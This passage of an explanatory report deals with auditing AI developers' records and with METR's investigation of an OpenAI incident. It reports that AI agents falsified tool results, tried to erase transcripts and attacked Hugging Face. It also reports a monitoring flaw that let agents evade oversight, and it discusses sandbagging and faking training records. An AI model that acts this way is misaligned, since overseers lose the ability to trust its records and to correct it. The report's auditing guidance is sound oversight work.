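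Other results are mixed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) had already found AI agents less reliable than human experts at this kind of work. In the copyright suits against OpenAI, an AI tool removed so much text from 20 million chat logs in 2025 that the judge called the logs unusable. But an automatic scan of OpenAI's past training runs found graders that had seen models' reasoning, an error that staff had overlooked. That scan looked for one well-defined fault, which is easier than judging an agent's motives. Despite the weaknesses of AI analysis, three people could not have examined this much text in six days without it.

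### How independent the investigation was

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with only a few days for reading. He is right about the time limit, since the researchers ran searches whose results they had no time to study. The comparison to destroyed wreckage goes too far, because OpenAI encrypted the research model rather than destroying it and could still let investigators run it. Until OpenAI does so, however, investigators are in much the same position as if the model had been destroyed.

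Wijk and colleagues consider the exercise an "excellent precedent" and argue that it is very valuable to involve outsiders early, while a company is still investigating. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, made staff available at a busy time, and supplied more data in response to doubts about completeness. They learned on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified tool results, and a company that wanted only a favourable report could have stopped after the second.

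The researchers also disclose a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this influenced some decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. The report's counts are probably more trustworthy than its tone or its praise of OpenAI.

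The third visit also gives the critics their best argument, because it depended on an invitation from OpenAI. Without it, the researchers would have had to publish on the basis of transcripts that covered roughly 30% of the attack messages. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who object that, as far as they know, the only people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want the United States to create a federal body for serious AI incidents, modelled on the agency that investigates plane crashes. It could hire outside experts such as METR and compel companies to hand over documents and testimony. On the first day, such an investigator could have demanded every transcript that mentioned the board, and it could then have examined the May training episodes and the break-in at OpenAI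 itself.

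## What the audited party's records cannot show, and how to report it

Even an investigator who can compel a company to hand over documents gets only the documents that exist, and the company or its AI agents wrote most of them. Some falsehoods will therefore pass every test of the records. An auditor who knows which ones can look for other evidence and avoid overstating what the audit shows.

### Activity that left no record

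If an agent does something that no program captures and no outsider notices, the auditor has nothing to test.

How much this matters depends on the size of the activity. A hidden training run on 2,000 of a company's 10,000 chips should be noticeable in the company's electricity use or its cloud provider's usage data. A fine-tuning job of 200 chip-hours would be about 0.001% of the 21.6 million chip-hours in the earlier budget, far too little to detect this way.

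Auditors sometimes infer from failed attempts that no attempt succeeded. For example, Wijk and colleagues were fairly confident that no agent in the Hugging Face attack had erased earlier entries from its transcript by 13 July, because the agents had tried hard to do so and had a long history of failing. This inference is sensible, but it assumes that the attempts they could see resembled any they couldn't see.

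### True records that someone has selected

A developer can mislead an auditor without falsifying any records. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in half of all test runs, and its developer hands over five runs in which it behaved well. If the developer ran the test only five times, it had a 3% chance of getting five good runs. If it ran the test ten times and picked the best five, it had a 62% chance. The five records look the same in both cases, so the auditor has to find out how many times the developer ran the test, for example from the job scheduler's history.

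Companies also choose which systems to show. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit correctly finds a company's main product well controlled but overlooks a riskier system, such as an internal tool with broader permissions. For the highest levels of assurance, they want auditors to compare the company's public and private documents, randomly sample its logs and account for its computing power.

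Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that, for now, AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This overstates their control over incidents with an outside victim, since Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The claim is much closer to the truth for incidents that stay inside a company.

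### Matching records from one source

If several records come from the same source, their agreement adds little evidence that they are accurate. Wirecard, a German payments company, falsely reported its cash holdings for years using records that agreed because they shared a source. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly in bank accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist.

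Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that, for three years, EY had not asked a Singapore bank to confirm balances that Wirecard claimed to hold there, relying instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. These agreed with Wirecard's books, but EY had not received them from the bank. EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world.

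People outside the audit did most to expose the fraud. A lawyer at Wirecard passed documents to the Financial Times, which began reporting on them in early 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded at first by filing a criminal complaint against the newspaper's reporters. In April 2020 KPMG, which Wirecard had hired for a special audit, reported that it could not verify important transactions. Two Philippine banks then said the documents bearing their names were false. In 2021 Germany gave its regulator stronger powers to investigate company accounts, increased auditors' liability, and required listed companies to change auditors after ten years.

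An AI auditor can ask a cloud provider or a customer the same direct question, if either holds a record of the events. If a dashboard draws its figures from a log, the report should count the two as one piece of evidence.

### Conduct that changes when an audit is expected

Regulators used to measure car emissions mainly in laboratories, using a published driving pattern. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise these tests and lower emissions during them. The laboratory records were accurate, because the cars did meet the limits there.

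Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The European Union introduced road tests for new models in 2017. That year Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges, including obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

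An AI company could similarly give auditors a more cautious version of its service than customers receive. Changing the hidden instructions, filters or available tools can alter a model's behaviour even if its weights stay the same. The model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors can use ordinary customer accounts and logs of real use as the equivalent of the road test. These checks help less if the model behaves differently whenever it expects someone to read its transcript.

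This problem mainly affects live tests and future records, not old logs whose hashes an outsider already holds.

### Claims that something was never used

A publisher may want to verify a developer's claim that it never trained a model on the publisher's articles. A single batch containing one article would disprove the claim. To confirm it, the auditor needs a complete account of every batch in every run that contributed to the model, including the training of any base model. Tests on the finished model can't replace this account, since membership tests often have unknown false-positive rates and models don't memorise everything they are trained on.

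Reproducing a model's weights by re-running the training does not prove which dataset the audited party used. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* shows that two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same weights.

Different batches of documents can produce the same weights because training averages over each batch. At each step, the software calculates how each document in the batch should change each weight, then applies the average. Suppose two documents call for changes of 2 and 4 to one weight. The average is 3. Two different documents that call for changes of 1 and 5 also give an average of 3, so the weight ends up the same. In a real model, the averages have to match closely across millions or billions of weights. But computers store each weight with limited precision, so a close enough match becomes exact. The paper's experiments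 with standard models and datasets produced such matches to within a small error at each step.

The paper is about machine unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of someone's data from a model. If training with or without those data could have produced the same weights, the weights cannot prove that the developer removed anything. The paper concludes that the developer has to provide auditable evidence of the procedure it followed. The same reasoning applies to a claim that a developer never used an article. A successful re-run shows that the listed data could have produced the weights, but not that the developer used those data.

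Later work suggests that such false accounts are harder to produce in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) compared the errors they leave with the ordinary variation between honest re-runs. The closest cases used a common 16-bit number format and false accounts that replaced single examples. In these cases, the errors were either about as large as ordinary variation or about ten times larger. How well they matched also varied during training.

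That variation matters because a false account has to pass the auditor's check in every batch that contains the document. Suppose a document appears in ten batches, and a false version of each batch has an 80% chance of falling within the auditor's tolerance. If the chances are independent, all ten will pass only 11% of the time. But this helps only if the auditor re-runs all ten batches. An auditor who re-runs just one will miss the falsehood 80% of the time.

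The ambiguity is therefore most serious when an auditor checks few steps or accepts a wide tolerance. If the auditor can repeat the training exactly, as researchers have done with small models, a false account that leaves any error will fail the check.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) also proposes selecting training batches with random numbers that anyone can verify, so that a developer can't pick convenient ones. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the trainer produces an append-only chain of records that lets others check whether a particular sample was used in training. The method offers full protection only if the checker has both the model and the training data. With the weights alone, it covers fewer kinds of false claim. Few frontier developers publish their training data, so the people who most need to check a claim would be limited to this weaker test.

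A careful answer to the publisher would be that the articles are not in the dataset the developer committed to before training, and that a stated number of re-run segments matched that dataset. The answer should also identify the runs the auditor never saw.

### Surprise, early commitments and penalties

An unannounced visit gives a company no time to prepare. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced visits only in AAL-4, their highest assurance level. Such visits alone are a poor way to find occasional misconduct. If misconduct occurs on 25 of 250 working days, a visit on a random day has a 10% chance of coinciding with it, and ten such visits have a 65% chance of doing so at least once. The inspector should therefore use the visit to secure records of the other days before anyone can change them.

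Access arrangements so far are much more predictable. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review from 21 July to 11 August 2026 in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. OpenAI had both researchers escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. This arrangement protects trade secrets, but it also shows the company what the researchers are examining.

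Early commitments better protect records, provided the company makes them before the auditor asks questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier cryptographic schemes for certifying models. Most either didn't specify when the company learns which data the auditor will use, or assumed the company's model or training data could be trusted. A company that knows the audit data in advance can prepare a model for those data, and the proof may then be valid but misleading. Even the schemes that avoid this problem certify a model only on the data in the audit, so the auditor still needs a representative sample.

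*OVIG* (2026) combines an early commitment with a financial penalty, for customers who pay a provider to train a model. The provider commits to its record of the training, a committee re-runs randomly chosen parts, and the provider gets paid only if all of them pass. For a provider that would receive $10 million and could save $1 million by cutting corners, cheating would lose money on average if the chance of detection were above 10%.

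An AI developer doesn't usually depend on its auditor for payment, so the penalty has to come from the contract or the law. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover for refusing documents or for giving it incorrect or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If the company put the chance of discovery at 5%, the expected fine would be at most €30 million, which could be less than what it would gain by releasing a model months earlier.

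In the United States, anyone who knowingly falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. This may deter an individual engineer more than a fine deters the company. Neither the prison term nor the fine clearly applies to a false log that a developer shows only to a private auditor, so the audit contract should specify its own penalty. Penalties also will not deter an AI agent that edits its transcript without the company's knowledge.

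### Staff who can speak

Employees may know about events that left no record. Suppose five engineers know about a hidden log store, and each has an independent 30% chance of telling an auditor. The auditor then has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal lowers each engineer's chance to 5%, the auditor's chance falls to 23%.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni says he also worked on the incident.

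Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement of 9 October. OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company also says there was a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described publicly, and denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries an NPR report, adds that OpenAI accused them of repeated violations that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

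The researchers dispute this. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He adds, "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, access she had asked it to remove nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

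*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, describes the investigation in more detail. The investigation followed an article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's model Astra. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, a messaging app, with an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators suspected that this researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of the METR and Redwood team, had leaked the information. Greenblatt denies leaking it. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

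Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. A company has good reason to investigate a leak of its model designs. Disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice, also destroy records that could have supported either side. But an employee can hardly follow a rule that the company won't identify even after dismissing him for breaking it.

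The effect on other staff matters to auditors whichever account is true. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. He has an interest in the dispute, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm his claim publicly. But an auditor who hears no complaints at OpenAI after October should treat that silence as weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than it would have been before. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, the three also feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with independent auditors. That has not happened. OpenAI named METR and three other assessors in November.

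Clear rules on working with outside safety organisations would help employees and protect legitimate secrets. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes the researchers asking OpenAI to specify how staff may work with such organisations. Anthropic's October agreement with METR comes closer to such a rule. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's staff should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

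Brundage and colleagues also call for protected whistleblowing channels and rewards. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. It doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who wants to tell one about an altered log still depends on company policy.

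### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors already have standard wording for uncertain conclusions. ISAE 3000 is an international standard for assurance about matters other than past financial figures. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) explains its two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, such as "the log was complete in all material respects". With limited assurance, the auditor states only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error.

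Readers can easily mistake "we found no sign of missing entries" for "no entries are missing". An auditor who did very little could truthfully write the first statement, so the report has to describe what the auditor did to look for missing entries. It should also name the assurance scheme it uses, because "limited assurance" is also what Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1.

ISAE 3000 requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A criterion such as "the log contains at least 98% of the storage requests that agents made in April" could meet this standard, but "the log is good" does not. Brown reports that the European Union based its audits of large online platforms on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. According to Brown, auditors could handle questions about procedures but had few criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved. Brown's firm,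 BABL AI, sells AI audits and lobbied for this approach, but admitting the shortage of criteria does little to serve its interests.

An error is material if it could change a reader's decision. One missing entry can matter more than many routine omissions, so the auditor needs limits on both the number and the kind of errors, and should set them before seeing the results. An auditor who already knows that a log lacks 3% of its entries may set the limit at 4%, which the log would meet.

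### Qualified conclusions and disclaimers

Financial auditors use four forms of conclusion, which work equally well for AI records:

| What the auditor found | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence and no material error | Unqualified | The April log was complete in all material respects. |
| A material error or lack of evidence that affects only one part | Qualified | The April log was complete in all material respects, except for entries from one data centre. |
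| Material errors that affect the whole record | Adverse | The April log was not complete. |
| Too little evidence, with possible effects on the whole record | Disclaimer | We give no conclusion, because we could not establish which log stores exist. |

A company that would otherwise receive an adverse conclusion may prefer a disclaimer, so the auditor should explain why evidence was missing, particularly if the company refused a request. When Wijk and colleagues wrote their first draft, they didn't yet know how complete their transcripts were, and the draft came close to a disclaimer.

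Their final report often uses the phrase "cannot rule out", for example about changes to the message board. The phrase is accurate, but it could describe a 1% chance or a 30% chance, so it helps that they also call such changes unlikely. When a sample provides a numerical bound, the auditor should report the number and keep "cannot rule out" for things nobody could measure.

Some results also depend on judgements that another auditor could reasonably make differently. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR warned that the measured ability depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts. In such cases, readers need the result under each reasonable treatment, or at least a warning like METR's.

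### Expiry and redaction

An audit of April's log remains true of April, but it is weaker evidence about the log the company keeps in May, because an update could cause the capture program to start losing entries the day after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse automatically after a material change. They concede that nobody has yet agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

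The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring is an example of a dated finding. METR and Redwood Research assessed the system as it was on and before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. They report OpenAI's statement that it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but add that they have not verified the fixes.

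A report should also tell readers what the company removed. METR's publications about OpenAI in 2026 had three different arrangements:

| Publication | OpenAI's control over the text | What evaluators could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | It had to review and approve the post | That its communications and legal team had this power |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | It could redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Where it made important redactions, and whether any remained that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe |
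| Pilot review of monitoring, October | It could redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Nothing about individual redactions without OpenAI's agreement |

The statement at the top of the August report, that nothing else important was missing, is useful because the researchers could not have made it if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe the removal. Readers still have to trust the researchers' judgement of what was important. For the October review, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got only a summary, so readers cannot infer anything from the fact that the summary doesn't mention redactions. METR and Redwood Research expect more openness in future evaluations.

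### A model conclusion

The following conclusion comes from an invented audit of an invented developer, Larkfield AI:

> We examined whether Larkfield AI's log contained the storage requests that its agents made in April 2026, and whether anyone had changed the log later. Before sampling, we decided that the log would be materially incomplete if it lacked more than 2% of requests or any incident known to us. Larkfield's cloud provider sent us a list of 2.4 million requests directly. After Larkfield had committed to its log, we randomly chose 600 requests from this list. We also traced 12 incidents that customers had reported to us. The log contained all 12 incidents and 598 of the 600 requests. The two missing requests were routine file reads during a server restart. We estimate that the log lacks 0.3% of the listed requests and, with 95% confidence, no more than about 1.05%, or 25,000 requests.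 The log matched all 711 hourly hashes that we received in April. In our opinion, the log was complete and unaltered in all material respects, except that we give no conclusion on later changes to entries from ten hours on 17 April, when nine hashes did not arrive. We assumed, without checking, that the provider's list was complete and that the agents used no other storage service. We did not test actions other than storage requests. Larkfield removed two customers' names from this report and nothing else. Our conclusion covers April 2026 only. Readers should not apply it to later logs if Larkfield has changed its agents' model, tools or logging software.

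The 25,000 requests could still include a serious incident that no customer reported, so the conclusion gives the number as well as the percentage. If Larkfield had supplied its own copy of the provider's list, the auditor would have had to get the list from the provider or decline to give a conclusion on completeness.
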